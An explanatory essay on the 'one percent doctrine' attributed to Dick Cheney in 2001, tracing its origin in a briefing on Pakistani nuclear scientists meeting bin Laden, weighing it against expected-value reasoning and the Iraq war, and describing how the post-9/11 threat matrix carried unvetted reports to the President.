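# The one percent doctrine and the volume of threat reports in American counterterrorism after 2001

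## What did Cheney say in 2001, and what was he responding to?

The one percent doctrine is a rule of American counterterrorism policy that the journalist Ron Suskind (2006) attributed to Dick Cheney, Vice President from 2001 to 2009, in a book of the same name. Under the rule, the government should respond to a one percent chance of a catastrophic attack as if the attack were certain. Cheney reportedly stated it in November 2001, two months after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington. In the same period, senior officials began to read the threat matrix, a daily list of reported terrorist plots, many of them unchecked. An official who accepted the rule had little reason to hold back a doubtful report. Critics came to fear that good reports would be missed among the doubtful ones.

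### A government expecting a second attack

On 11 September 2001 nineteen members of al-Qaeda, the Islamist organisation that Osama bin Laden led from Afghanistan, hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died.

Almost everyone in senior office assumed that more attacks were coming. Two months after September 11th, by Suskind's account, top officials were talking about a "second wave". Anthrax attacks that autumn added to the fear. Someone had posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making seventeen others ill. The FBI eventually concluded that an American army scientist had sent them, but nobody knew that in November 2001, and al-Qaeda was an obvious suspect.

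Al-Qaeda did have an anthrax project. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the government's effort after the attacks to find out which weapons of mass destruction al-Qaeda had, wrote in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010) that bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, ran it personally. According to Harmouch (2026), a Pakistani microbiologist and a Malaysian army captain had set up a laboratory and obtained strains of anthrax, and only the American invasion of Afghanistan stopped them. American officials also believed that bin Laden almost certainly had access to VX, a nerve agent.

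Senior officials learned of all this mostly from three agencies. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits informants abroad and writes analysis for the President; in 2001 its director, George Tenet, also oversaw the other intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is a police force with a domestic intelligence role, so it normally handles tips about plots inside the United States.

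In one case from May 2002, the NSA intercepted a message from one of bin Laden's deputies to a man in Saudi Arabia with the alias "Swift Sword". The NSA's director telephoned the CIA about it, and Tenet then took the warning to the Saudi ambassador. Nobody knew the man's real name. Saudi police later arrested him among a group of suspects and released him for lack of evidence. According to Suskind, an informant told the CIA who he was only after his release.

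The expectation of a second wave lasted well beyond 2001. In the spring of 2003 the same informant reported that al-Zawahiri had called off a plan to release hydrogen cyanide gas in the New York subway. Even the cancellation became a reason to expect a worse attack when Cheney asked his briefers whether al-Zawahiri had called off the plot because it was not big enough.

### The briefing and the remark

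At the November 2001 meeting in the White House Situation Room, Tenet and other CIA officers briefed Cheney and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, on a report from Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan. According to the report, bin Laden and al-Zawahiri had sat around a campfire with Pakistani nuclear scientists a few weeks before the attacks and talked about what might be possible.

Accounts of the report differ in small ways. *Time*'s introduction to Suskind's extract mentions one scientist, while the *South China Morning Post*'s review mentions two and puts the meeting three weeks before 11 September. A PBS NewsHour transcript names bin Laden's companion as "Zarqawi", a different militant, which is probably a mishearing.

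Cheney first called the danger a "low-probability, high-impact event" and said that the country would have to deal with it in a way it had not yet worked out. In the passage that Suskind read aloud on PBS NewsHour when the book came out, Cheney then said that if there was "a 1 percent chance" that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda towards a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it "as a certainty, in terms of our response." What mattered, he went on, was how the country responded, and not "our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence".

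Cheney's remark has two parts, one of which sets a threshold. "Preponderance of evidence" is the standard of American civil courts, where a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. Cheney's figure lowers the threshold from just over fifty percent to one percent.

The one percent in Cheney's quoted words is the chance that certain scientists are helping al-Qaeda, which is much higher than the chance that a bomb goes off in an American city. For illustration, if the chance of help were one in a hundred, and al-Qaeda with that help had a one in ten chance of finishing a weapon, the chance of a finished weapon by that route would be one in a thousand.

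Retellings changed the meaning of the one percent almost at once. The Christian Science Monitor's *Has life in America gotten any safer since 9/11?* presented it as a plot's chance of success. The Week's *The One Percent Doctrine*, a digest of the first reviews, cites Michiko Kakutani of the New York Times, who described it as the chance that terrorists were ready to use weapons of mass destruction. Some of these thresholds are far easier to meet than others, and people who argue over the doctrine are often arguing over different ones. Even the general version, a one percent chance of a catastrophic attack, differs from what Cheney reportedly said.

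The other part, in Cheney's second sentence, removes the estimate of a threat's likelihood from the decision about how to respond. Normally an analyst makes that estimate, and an official then uses it to decide how much to do. In a mid-2006 interview with The American Prospect, Suskind treated this change as the central point, saying that the rule "separates analysis from action" and makes mere suspicion the standard for using American power.

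The two parts are hard to reconcile, because "one percent" is itself an estimate, and somebody has to judge that the chance is one in a hundred rather than one in a hundred thousand. Nobody offers such a judgement in the passage that Suskind read out. The number seems to mean something looser, like "we can't rule it out", and almost any report would meet that threshold.

### Where the wording comes from

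The familiar wording is Suskind's. He was not at the meeting and reconstructed it in a book that he told Democracy Now! rested on two years of investigation. The review in Commonweal found no indication that he had interviewed Bush or Cheney, and suggested he had relied almost exclusively on Tenet and other CIA people. By 2006 many in the CIA felt the White House was blaming them for its own mistakes over Iraq. Suskind said much the same in his interviews, but denied any personal allegiance to Tenet.

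The report of Cheney's words probably came from people at the agency whose analysis, by the same account, he had just set aside. That doesn't mean they made it up, but it is a reason to be careful with the sharper phrases. An aggrieved analyst would remember a line like "it's not about our analysis", or would remember it as a little blunter than it was.

Officials challenged other parts of the book when it appeared. Richard Clarke, who had run counterterrorism at the White House, doubted the subway plot and said reports that specific are usually invented. John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, rejected Suskind's claim that Abu Zubaydah, an early and much-publicised prisoner, had been a minor figure. In Suskind's favour, Mowatt-Larssen repeats in his own paper that al-Zawahiri cancelled the subway attack for "something better", but he appears in Suskind's book and so isn't a fully independent witness.

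Newspapers did little to settle any of this. Media Matters, a group that campaigns against conservative bias in the press, complained in *Media overlook crucial questions raised by Suskind's new book* that print coverage in late June 2006 had consisted almost entirely of book reviews. The gist of Cheney's remark is better established than its exact words.

### What the scientists had done

The scientists belonged to Ummah Tameer-e-Nau (UTN), a Pakistani charity run, according to Harmouch, by retired nuclear scientists and military officers. Much of the public record on the group comes from Tenet, who published a memoir in 2007, so here too the account is mostly the CIA's.

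UTN's head, Bashiruddin Mahmood, had run Pakistan's Khushab reactor, which makes plutonium. His superiors had forced him to retire over his extremist sympathies. He wrote books that predicted an apocalypse and linked nuclear weapons to sunspots. Some time before August 2001 he offered to set up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes for al-Qaeda and, separately, for Libya. Libya's intelligence chief later assured the Americans that his government would have no dealings with UTN.

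Pakistani intelligence detained many UTN members on 23 October 2001 at the CIA's request, so the response to this threat had already begun by the time Cheney spoke. Tenet flew to Pakistan to press President Pervez Musharraf, who at first answered that men in caves could not do such a thing, but agreed within the hour to act. Musharraf's best nuclear expert, A. Q. Khan, had also assured him that UTN posed no danger. Khan was then selling nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

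The Pakistanis arrested Mahmood again in November, and he confessed that he had met bin Laden around a campfire that summer and discussed how al-Qaeda could build a nuclear device. Mahmood had drawn a very rough sketch of one. He had also told bin Laden that the project was beyond him, because making the nuclear material would take a billion dollars' worth of infrastructure. Bin Laden asked what would happen if he already had the material. A search of UTN's office in Kabul turned up crude documents on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, including handwritten notes in Arabic and the results of internet searches.

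Bin Laden's question was serious. Jamal al-Fadl, a defector, had testified in a New York court in early 2001 that al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in Sudan in 1993 and 1994 for $1.5 million. He had seen the container but not its contents, and had only heard later that they were genuine. In November 2001 bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that he held chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent, and al-Zawahiri claimed in the same interview that al-Qaeda had bought suitcase bombs. No evidence has emerged to support either claim, and Mowatt-Larssen, who took the threat as seriously as anyone, conceded that much of the leadership's talk might have been sabre-rattling or deliberate deception.

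Cheney's question was whether Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda towards a nuclear weapon. The answer turned out to be much closer to yes than one percent suggests, if a sketch and an evening's advice count as help. But Mahmood's confession suggests that al-Qaeda was nowhere near having a bomb, which was what people feared. Harmouch credits American policy, arguing that the group might have acquired or built a working device if the United States had not destroyed its base in Afghanistan and won Pakistan's cooperation. Nobody can test that claim, but the meeting did take place and bin Laden's interest was real.

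### Signal, noise and the terms around them

The campfire story reached Washington as a threat report, which is a recorded claim from any source, checked or not, that an attack may be coming. Reports that point to a real plot are called signal, and the rest are noise. Vetting means checking a report's source and content before passing it on. Much of the checking of the campfire report happened after the Vice President had heard it, when interrogators questioned Mahmood.

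The base rate is the share of all reports that concern a real plot, before any are examined. If ten reports in every thousand do, the base rate is one percent. Cheney's one percent was a separate figure that described a single report, about which the CIA already knew a fair amount.

A false alarm is a warning of an attack that nobody was preparing, and it is often very hard to identify afterwards. In June 2003 the American government warned of a high probability that al-Qaeda would attack with weapons of mass destruction within two years, and no such attack came. Mowatt-Larssen asks whether officials had exaggerated the threat for political purposes, the intelligence was wrong, or somebody had neutralised the danger in time. All three cases look the same to the public, although there was a plot only in the last.

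In the preface to the Belfer Center's *Islam and the Bomb*, dated January 2011, he still warned that al-Qaeda was laying the groundwork for a large attack on the United States, possibly within a year or two. Even if he was mistaken, he wrote, it was "better to overestimate the enemy than to underestimate him." No attack on the scale he feared followed. Cheney counted the absence of another attack as a success. Asked in January 2009 what the administration had accomplished, he first cited "something that didn't happen", according to The American Presidency Project's *Interview of the Vice President By Jim Lehrer* (2009).

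### Was it ever a working rule?

Suskind argues more broadly that the remark became policy. He told The American Prospect that it "ends up guiding U.S. policies for years to come" and that officials used it in many settings. In a passage of the book that Consortium News quotes, he writes of evidence that "the bar was set so low that the word itself almost didn't apply."

*The One Percent Doctrine*, an early and largely admiring post in Washington Monthly, pointed out that the administration had obviously not treated every one percent threat as a certainty. The post saw the doctrine as a licence for officials to act whenever they liked and skip the policy discussion, since nearly anything has a one percent chance of happening. It found Bush and Cheney's conduct in the first frightening months understandable, even honourable, but blamed them for governing the same way a year later, when they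 knew far more about the enemy.

Anonymous Liberal (2006), a guest writer on Glenn Greenwald's blog, criticized the government for applying the rule inconsistently. In *Applying the "One Percent Doctrine" in a Vacuum*, the writer admitted to not having read the book, but thought it was not crazy to take a one percent chance of a nuclear explosion very seriously. The writer argued that a government that believed in the rule would have secured the ports first, since they were the most likely route for a smuggled bomb. Yet more than four years later, inspectors were still opening only a very small share of shipping containers, and chemical and nuclear plants had received even less protection. The writer suspected that the government set the rule aside wherever business objected to the cost.

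That is strong evidence against a strict rule telling officials what to do whenever the chance of catastrophe passes a fixed mark. The doctrine could still have been a licence, which can shape policy for years even if officials apply it unevenly. Cheney died in November 2025, at 84 according to *Dick Cheney, former Vice President and trailblazer of ‘unitary executive theory,’ dies* (Woodward and Lichtenberg, 2025). Obituarists remembered him for a wider outlook, and Tandon (2025), in an assessment for the news agency AFP, recalled his advocacy of pre-emptive war. The doctrine fits that outlook, but Cheney could have favoured pre-emptive war without it.

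In the case that prompted the remark, treating the threat as a certainty led to fairly modest steps. Pakistan detained and questioned some elderly scientists. Bush, who had the CIA's assessment of UTN when he met Vladimir Putin in Texas on 14 November, asked whether every Russian nuclear weapon was secure, and Putin replied that he could vouch only for the period since he took office. Most of these steps were meant to gather information, so the response was still largely analysis. They were also minor compared with the invasion of Iraq, which critics soon cited as the doctrine's main application.

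## Does it make sense to treat a one percent chance as a certainty?

Most people who study risk would agree with Cheney that a small chance of an enormous loss can justify an expensive response, and that officials who wait for proof may wait too long. The mathematician Paulos (2006) pointed out in *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine* that doctors routinely vaccinate people against diseases that far fewer than one in a hundred would catch. The problem with Cheney's doctrine is that it treats a small chance as a certainty.

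### Weighing a threat the ordinary way

The usual method compares the loss that a response is likely to prevent with the price of responding. Posner (2007), in *Decision Theory and the War in Iraq*, gave the general form: take the alternatives, multiply the benefits and costs of each by the chance that they will come about, and choose the one with the greatest surplus. Richard Posner was a federal judge known for applying economics to law. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* applies the same test to preventive action, where officials also have to ask how likely the action is to work. As a formula, a government should respond to a threat if

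p × r × L > c

Here p is the probability of the attack, L is the loss it would cause, c is the cost of the response, and r is the share of the loss that the response averts.

A government could justify spending a great deal on an unlikely but catastrophic threat without pretending that it was certain. In *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006), Jessica Stern, a terrorism scholar at Harvard, and Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke, considered a one percent annual chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people. They counted that as 5,000 expected deaths a year, and added that the risk might deserve even more weight because people seem to mind one great disaster more than the same number of separate deaths. At $6.5 million per American life, the value in their tables, 5,000 deaths amount to a loss of $32.5 billion a year.

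Officials can easily overlook how much of the loss a measure would avert. The Soufan Center's *The Value of an Analytic Imagination* (2012) describes American missile defence as a product of one percent thinking. By 2011 the system had cost $35 billion and had failed seven of fifteen highly controlled tests. If those tests are any guide, it would stop little more than half of the missiles fired at it. Terrorists also adapt to defences. Stern and Wiener note that when airports installed metal detectors, attackers found other ways to strike at planes, and when embassies put up concrete barriers, attackers built bigger bombs. A measure that only moves an attack somewhere else averts little of the loss, even if the attack was certain to come.

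### A hundred threats at five billion dollars each

Treating a one percent chance of an attack as a certainty multiplies the most a government can justify spending to prevent it by a hundred. Suppose that an attack would cause $100 billion of damage and that a response would prevent it completely. At one percent, the expected loss is $1 billion, so the response is worth at most that much. If the attack is treated as certain, the limit rises to $100 billion.

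Now suppose that officials face 100 separate threats of this kind, each with a one percent chance of being real, and that each response costs $5 billion. Officials who follow the doctrine respond to all of them and spend $500 billion. On average one of the hundred threats is real, so they avert an expected loss of $100 billion. If the threats are independent, there is also about a 37 percent chance that none is real and the spending prevents nothing. Officials who follow the ordinary rule respond to none of the threats and accept a 63 percent chance of at least one attack. Politicians would find that choice hard to defend after an attack, but responding to every threat costs five times the expected damage.

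If each response costs $0.5 billion, responding to all hundred threats costs $50 billion and averts an expected $100 billion in losses, so officials should act under either rule.

Rearranging the formula gives c / (r × L) as the lowest probability at which a response is worth its cost. This threshold is 5 percent for the $5 billion response, 0.5 percent for the $0.5 billion response, and 0.01 percent for a $10 million response. One percent is the right threshold only when the response costs one percent of the loss it averts. It is too low for more expensive responses and too high for cheaper ones. An official who applied it strictly would ignore some threats below one percent that deserved attention, including the rare diseases in Paulos's example.

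Paulos also imagined a gambler who followed Cheney. The chance of rolling a twelve with two dice is one in thirty-six, nearly three percent, so the gambler would treat the roll as certain and bet his house on it. The joke shows how much the size of the stake matters, which Cheney, as quoted, did not mention. It is a little unfair, since Cheney was talking about preventing catastrophes, not winning prizes.

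The ordinary rule can also produce absurd results when the loss has no upper limit. Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, relays a parody of Posner by a satirist called the Medium Lobster, who put the probability of an attack from the moon at five in a billion and the cost at the end of civilisation and all life on earth. At those odds, a $5 billion response is justified only if the loss reaches a billion billion dollars. Anyone who assigns human extinction a cost that high can justify the spending, so the formula needs honest limits on L as well as an honest estimate of p. John Mueller, a political scientist who thinks politicians inflate the terrorist threat, disputes the size of L. According to a review of his book *Overblown* in The New Republic, he argues that the country can absorb even an attack that kills thousands, provided it doesn't overreact. If he is right, the doctrine could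 apply only to nuclear weapons and perhaps a few other threats, far fewer than officials worried about after 2001.

### One percent and sixty percent

Officials rarely consider one report at a time. Suppose two reports arrive on the same morning, each about an attack that would cause $100 billion of damage. Analysts give one a one percent chance of being true and the other sixty percent. The expected losses are $1 billion and $60 billion, so anyone with only one team would send it after the more likely plot. The doctrine treats both reports as certain, which makes both expected losses $100 billion and leaves officials no reason to prefer either.

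Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, made this complaint in a 2008 review for the London Review of Books. He compared the homeland security agencies to the mathematician John Nash, who during his illness saw coded threats in magazine articles and had "no way of ordering priorities".

Officials who follow the doctrine could still rank threats by the size of the loss, but that would make things worse, because the most lurid report would come first whether or not anyone believed it. Evans (2012), in *Nightmare Scenario*, treats the doctrine as one of the clearest cases of what the security expert Bruce Schneier calls "worst-case thinking", where imagination takes the place of thought. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already described the mental habit behind it. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2003) argues that people feeling strong emotion concentrate on how bad an outcome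 would be and give little thought to how likely it is. Terrorists seem to understand and exploit this. An official who adopts the doctrine turns the habit into policy when the public is already prone to it.

The loss of ranking also affects a response already under way. Suppose investigators find that the informant behind the sixty percent report lied about half of it, and the chance falls to five percent. Officials would ordinarily scale back, but under the doctrine they still treat five percent as a certainty and continue as before. Petzold (2006) argued in *Summer Reading* that further research becomes superfluous once a hunch has met the one percent test, and that officials who have committed enormous resources then have to ignore evidence against the hunch. The Soufan Center makes a similar argument using a hypothetical government that spends billions on a fence it had chosen in advance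 as its response. Such a government will eventually bend its analysis to justify the fence or push the analysts aside.

Analysts have their own reasons to overstate threats. Stern and Wiener cite Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general who studied his country's intelligence failures over Iraq. He thought that analysts had exaggerated because gloomy assessments protected them. People treat an analyst who correctly predicts disaster as a hero, and they are too relieved to complain when the prediction is wrong.

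### When the response is dangerous

The responses so far have cost only money, but one of Paulos's examples involves a risk to health. An older woman has had a sore throat and felt tired for months. Her doctor puts the chance of cancer at one percent, but starts her on chemotherapy because further tests would take too long. If she doesn't have cancer, the treatment is the main threat to her health.

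Stern and Wiener call such a threat a countervailing risk, a danger that the response creates or makes worse. They think governments should weigh the reduction in the original risk and any side benefits against the costs and the countervailing risks. In the terms used above, if a response has a probability q of causing a new loss M, it is worthwhile only when p × r × L is greater than c + q × M.

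The doctrine has no consistent way to deal with the risk that a response will cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If a one percent chance that an enemy has a bomb counts as certain, a one percent chance that an invasion will put a bomb in terrorists' hands should count as certain too. The government would then have to both invade and not invade. Officials can escape the contradiction only by applying the rule to the threat and not to their own response, and Cheney gave no reason for doing that. Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* raises the same difficulty for precaution in general, since there are risks on every side, including those that precautions create.

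Critics most often cite the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Stern and Wiener start from the National Security Strategy of September 2002, which called for action against emerging threats "even if uncertainty remains" about the time and place of an attack. They read it as a version of the Precautionary Principle, the idea in environmental law that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against serious or irreversible harm. Stronger forms of the principle also shift the burden of proof, so that a company, for example, has to show that its chemical is safe. The Bush administration similarly required Saddam Hussein to show that he had no weapons of mass destruction. Hans Blix, who led the United Nations weapons inspectors, complained afterwards that the administration had treated "unaccounted for" as equal to "existing". Elsewhere the administration scorned the principle, and its chief regulatory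 official called it "a mythical concept, perhaps like a unicorn".

No weapons turned up. American investigators concluded that Iraq had essentially destroyed its stocks soon after the Gulf War of 1991 and had closed its last biological weapons plant by 1996. Stern and Wiener thought it plausible that the war had not reduced the risk of an attack on America or Europe with such weapons.

The Iraq war cost much more than officials had suggested. The administration had implied a bill of under $100 billion, and evidently dismissed its economic adviser Lawrence Lindsey for saying publicly that it might be up to twice that. Before the war, the economist William Nordhaus estimated a cost of roughly $100 billion to $1.9 trillion over a decade. By June 2005 direct spending had passed $150 billion. A study by Wallsten and Kosec during the war, which put a money value on deaths and injuries, estimated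 costs of $428 billion for 2003 to 2005 and savings of $116 billion, mostly from ending the killing under Saddam. It left out any effect on oil prices or terrorism. Estimates of civilian deaths at that stage ranged from about 24,000, in a running tally of reported deaths, to 100,000 or more, in a household survey that *The Lancet* published.

The Iraq war also created risks of its own. The occupation gave al-Qaeda a recruiting argument and tied down troops who might have been needed against Iran or North Korea, both much closer to having the weapons that Iraq lacked. Iraqi authorities reported that thieves had taken 380 tons of high explosives, which international inspectors had sealed and asked the Americans to guard. Stern and Wiener also feared that other countries would disbelieve the next American warning, even if it was true. They acknowledged some possible benefits, including Libya's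 decision to give up its nuclear programme, though Libya had reportedly been looking for a deal since the Clinton years.

One of Stern and Wiener's points would hold even if the intelligence had been right. An invasion with poorly guarded borders is most dangerous when the weapons exist, because somebody could carry them off or a cornered ruler could give them to terrorists. They conclude that a real threat isn't enough to justify acting, since the response may still do more harm than good. A government also doesn't need to be sure that a threat is real before it acts. In the public argument over Iraq, people focused almost entirely on whether the weapons existed and missed both points.

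It is harder to say how much of this is due to the one percent doctrine. Petzold blames it for the war and for Guantánamo, as Suskind largely does. But the London Review of Books review observes that very few of those who sincerely thought Iraq might have such weapons would have put the odds as low as one percent, and that one in three or one in five was closer to their view. George Tenet told the President that the case was a "slam dunk". An official needs no special doctrine to take a one-in-five threat seriously. Stern and Wiener themselves allow that even a low probability might have justified the war under the ordinary rule if the forecasts of a cheap, quick campaign had been sound, but they doubt that anyone did the calculation carefully. Iraq is therefore weak evidence about the one percent threshold, but much better evidence about what happens when officials concentrate on the probability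 of a threat and neglect the other terms in the calculation. The doctrine's emphasis on "our response" could easily encourage that neglect, but so could overconfidence.

Stern and Wiener wanted a White House office to review counterterrorism measures before the government adopted them, as one already does for health and environmental regulations. There were months to carry out such a review before the Iraq war, although advocates of preventive war would object that there is no time for reviews. Both governments said afterwards that they had used those months to try diplomacy.

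### The case for precaution

Cheney's critics concede more to him than the jokes about dice and chemotherapy suggest, and Sunstein and Posner concede the most.

Sunstein (2006) argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that when a loss would be permanent and nobody knows how large or likely it is, a government should be willing to pay now to keep the power to prevent it later. He compares this to buying a financial option, where an investor pays a small sum today for the right to make a bigger decision when more is known. Watching a suspect or locking up loose uranium fits that description well, but going to war does not, because war is also irreversible and committing an army in one place leaves a government with fewer options elsewhere.

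Sunstein defends a further principle for catastrophes, which calls for special precautions against the worst case. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) supports it by arguing that people sometimes fail to see how large the expected value of a catastrophic loss is, and that politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. It also distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where nobody can responsibly state them. *Laws of Fear* limits the principle to the most serious dangers and combines it with close attention to costs and benefits. That attention separates Sunstein from Cheney, although he noticed the similarity himself. *Going Cheney on climate* (2009), a newspaper column reprinted by Cayman Compass that favours applying Cheney's logic to global warming, quotes Sunstein remarking that Al Gore could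 be read as arguing for the same kind of precaution.

Cheney's best argument was probably that the odds were unknown. In November 2001 nobody could have said whether the chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda was one in a hundred or one in five. The Soufan Center calls a one percent figure based on conjecture essentially meaningless, since the real probability could be anything from zero to certainty. But this also means the real probability could have been well above one percent, and past intelligence errors gave officials some reason to fear that it was. The political scientist Peter Feaver, whom Stern and Wiener quote, listed eleven occasions between 1949 and 2003 on which a country's weapons programme turned out to be more advanced than American intelligence had thought, including Iraq's in 1991.

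When several estimates are all defensible, a cautious official might judge each action by the worst of them. *Worst Case Scenario Thinking in a Dangerous World* presents this as the doctrine's unstated reasoning, and warns that officials who reason this way find it harder to change their minds as evidence comes in. The method has merit, but it doesn't justify treating a threat as certain. If analysts disagree over whether the chance that a threat is real is 0.1 percent or 10 percent, the cautious official should use 10 percent. In the earlier example, that would justify the $5 billion response but not a $50 billion one, which the doctrine would allow.

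Posner (2004), in *Preventive War Commentary*, defended preventive war. He admitted that the missing Iraqi weapons showed how hard it is to gauge a future threat, but did not find this a compelling argument against striking first. He argued that the probability is always below one when a country attacks preventively, because the enemy might have changed his mind, so a demand for certainty would rule out every preventive war. Healy (2005), in *Posner forgets himself again*, reproduces an example in which Posner supposes a 50 percent chance of an attack that would cost the victim 100, which gives an expected cost of 50. If the victim spends 15 on stronger defences, the expected cost of an attack falls to 20, for a total of 35, so a preventive strike that removed the danger would have to cost less than 35 in all. Posner keeps the probability at a half throughout. If he had set it to one, as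 Cheney proposed, a far costlier war would have passed the test. Healy complains that Posner was less careful elsewhere, arguing from unknown odds that it was better to be safe than sorry.

### Investigate as if certain, or attack as if certain?

These defences all work best for responses that use few resources, leave other choices open, and help officials find out whether the threat is real. Inquiry usually does all three.

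If investigators could find out for sure whether each of the hundred threats was real, at $50 million per threat, checking all of them would cost $5 billion. On average they would find one real plot, and stopping it would cost another $5 billion. The government would then spend $10 billion to avert the same expected $100 billion in losses that it spent $500 billion to avert when it responded to every threat. Real investigations are slower and miss things, but even if they missed half of the real plots, the expected losses averted would still far exceed the spending.

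It is therefore defensible to investigate a one percent threat of that size as if it were certain, which is roughly how the United States responded to the campfire report in 2001. The same rule is not defensible for an attack, which is expensive and irreversible, creates new dangers, and is usually a poor way to find out in time whether the threat was real.

The line between investigating a threat and acting on it can blur, because some ways of gathering information do serious harm. Waldron points out in the London Review of Books that the doctrine could justify torture. Many people who oppose torture make an exception for a prisoner who knows where a nuclear bomb is about to go off. If a small chance that a prisoner knows this is treated as a certainty, the exception covers almost anyone an interrogator suspects. Petzold makes a similar argument about detention. If there is a one percent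 chance that a detainee would release poison gas in the subway, the government can never let him go, and it can't try him either, since no American court convicts on a one percent chance. Treating a one percent suspicion as certain is safe only if the inquiry would be acceptable when the suspicion is false, as it is ninety-nine times in a hundred.

Even a harmless investigation costs money. In the example, stopping a real plot saves the government $95 billion, which is the damage less the cost of stopping the plot. Investigating a report with a one percent chance of being true is therefore worth up to $950 million. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the investigation is worth at most $9.5 million, so spending $50 million on it is a waste. The government has to distinguish between the two kinds of report before it starts investigating.

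## How did unvetted reports reach the President?

After 11 September 2001, officials did little to sort threat reports before they reached the White House. They put reports on the threat matrix, often within a day, and investigators checked them afterwards. The President and his advisers therefore began each morning with reports that a junior officer might once have thrown away.

Before the attacks, the President and the officials under him were not all reading the same reports, even when threat reporting rose sharply in the spring of 2001. CIA staff chose six to eight short articles on a wide range of subjects for the President's Daily Brief. The Attorney General and the FBI director, who were responsible for stopping plots inside the United States, did not receive it. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, they got another daily publication that usually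 contained less information, to protect sources. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, saw a lot of reporting on terrorism, but not what the CIA, the FBI and the NSA kept to themselves.

### From the tip to the Oval Office

The Christian Science Monitor's *Is more terror in US inevitable?*, from May 2002, dates the matrix to shortly after the attacks. The Independent's *Decision taken to act on one warning out of many*, from late October 2001, cites a Washington Post report that the matrix contained 100 threats the day after the attacks. Officials were certainly using it by October, so Cheney's remark in November cannot have prompted them to create it.

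Some entries came from intercepted messages, satellite images, prisoners or friendly foreign governments. The weakest came from paid informants, e-mails to government websites, and "walk-ins", people who turn up at an embassy and offer information. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, told the Senate in May 2002 that on any given day nine-tenths of the entries probably came from walk-ins, some of whom were testing how the United States would react.

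An intake officer wrote down what a source said and decided whether to pass it on. Officers would once have stopped most poor reports at this stage. In *Chasing Ghosts* (2016), John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart quote the journalist Garrett Graff, who found that Oval Office briefings now covered claims nobody would have written down a few weeks earlier. They also quote Philip Mudd, a CIA analyst who later worked at the FBI. He thought an officer's first conversations with a source might inevitably produce embellished reports, but he and his colleagues still "felt obligated to disseminate" them.

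FBI field offices could also report directly to senior management through the "Urgent Reports" that Robert Mueller, the FBI director, had introduced. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General examined 42 of these reports from March 2003 in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Improve the Sharing of Intelligence* (2003). Only 11 had even a suspected connection to international terrorism. The rest included nine bomb threats, a missing child and a case of voter fraud, and many did not seem urgent.

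Early each morning, staff at the CIA's Counter-Terrorism Center in Virginia compiled the matrix, a joint product of the CIA and the FBI. Formally titled "Terrorist Threats to U.S. Interests Worldwide", it was a table that listed each threat's type of source, target, group involved, method of attack and assessed credibility, along with the action taken. The compilers combined reports about the same threat and used a code to disguise the sources. During 2003 the work moved to the Terrorist Threat Integration Center, a new joint office then at CIA headquarters.

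Robert Mueller received the matrix in his morning briefing, a Top Secret packet that also covered FBI cases and surveillance of suspects. He, Tenet and Attorney General John Ashcroft then briefed Bush in the Oval Office. Anderson (2003), reporting for the Associated Press, called the matrix the crux of these briefings. The national security adviser, the secretaries of state and defense, and the joint chiefs of staff also received it. Twice a day, officials from eight to fifteen agencies discussed the latest threats by secure video link. At five in the afternoon, Tenet reviewed the matrix again at a meeting of more than thirty people.

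It is less clear how much of the matrix Bush read. Mudd writes that the President read all of it, and The Christian Science Monitor described it in 2002 as the first item he reviewed each morning. But the Inspector General found in 2003 that the President received a separate report summarising the most important information. Perhaps the practice had changed by then, or perhaps Bush saw both. In his memoir, Bush recalls waking at night for months, worried about what he had read, so if he saw only the summary, it was enough to worry him.

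### An e-mail from the Philippines

One entry on the matrix described a threat from the Philippines to attack the United States "unless blackmail money was paid". Graff found the e-mail behind it, which Mueller and Stewart reproduce. The sender addressed it to "Dear America", demanded a sum of dollars written as a string of more than forty nines, and signed off with "MUHAHAHA".

The entry was accurate. It gave a place, a target and a demand, and it fitted the table's columns. But it left out the absurd sum and the cartoon laugh, which would have let any reader dismiss the threat in seconds. Marc Sageman, who worked in intelligence for years, found that in threat reporting generally "much is lost in the transcription" when officers turn raw intelligence into reports, and that they usually give the worst interpretation the most attention.

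Although the e-mail itself showed that the threat was a joke, the FBI traced the sender and passed the information to the Philippine police, who visited his parents.

In October 2001, a woman told the authorities that her Middle Eastern husband and his friends were planning to attack the Sears Tower in Chicago. The FBI detained the men, and the CIA reported in the next threat matrix that the bureau might have broken up an al-Qaeda cell. Investigators then learned that the woman was angry because her husband had a second wife. They found evidence of an arranged-marriage scheme but no plot, according to The Independent. Any sensible officer would have passed on her tip, but it was a mistake to tell the country's leaders about a possible al-Qaeda cell before anyone had checked her story.

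Mudd explains that the matrix listed a threat when it was new and again only if more information came in. Officials in the video conferences discussed what had become of earlier threats, but someone who saw only the matrix could easily read an alarming entry and never learn that it had been discredited a few days later.

### How much did the compilers leave out?

According to both early newspaper accounts, the matrix included only threats the CIA considered credible. A year later an official told Anderson, "We put everything in there", and others said this included known hoaxes. Robert Mueller described the matrix to Congress as a list of every threat against the United States in the past 24 hours.

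The Inspector General's staff counted between 2 and 19 entries a day over sixteen days in early 2003, with an average of about 11. Bush's memoir gives a similar figure, 400 specific threats a month, or about 13 a day. The FBI was pursuing far more tips than that, so "everything" cannot be literally true. Somebody was leaving out most reports, but the standard for inclusion was low enough that the Philippine e-mail met it.

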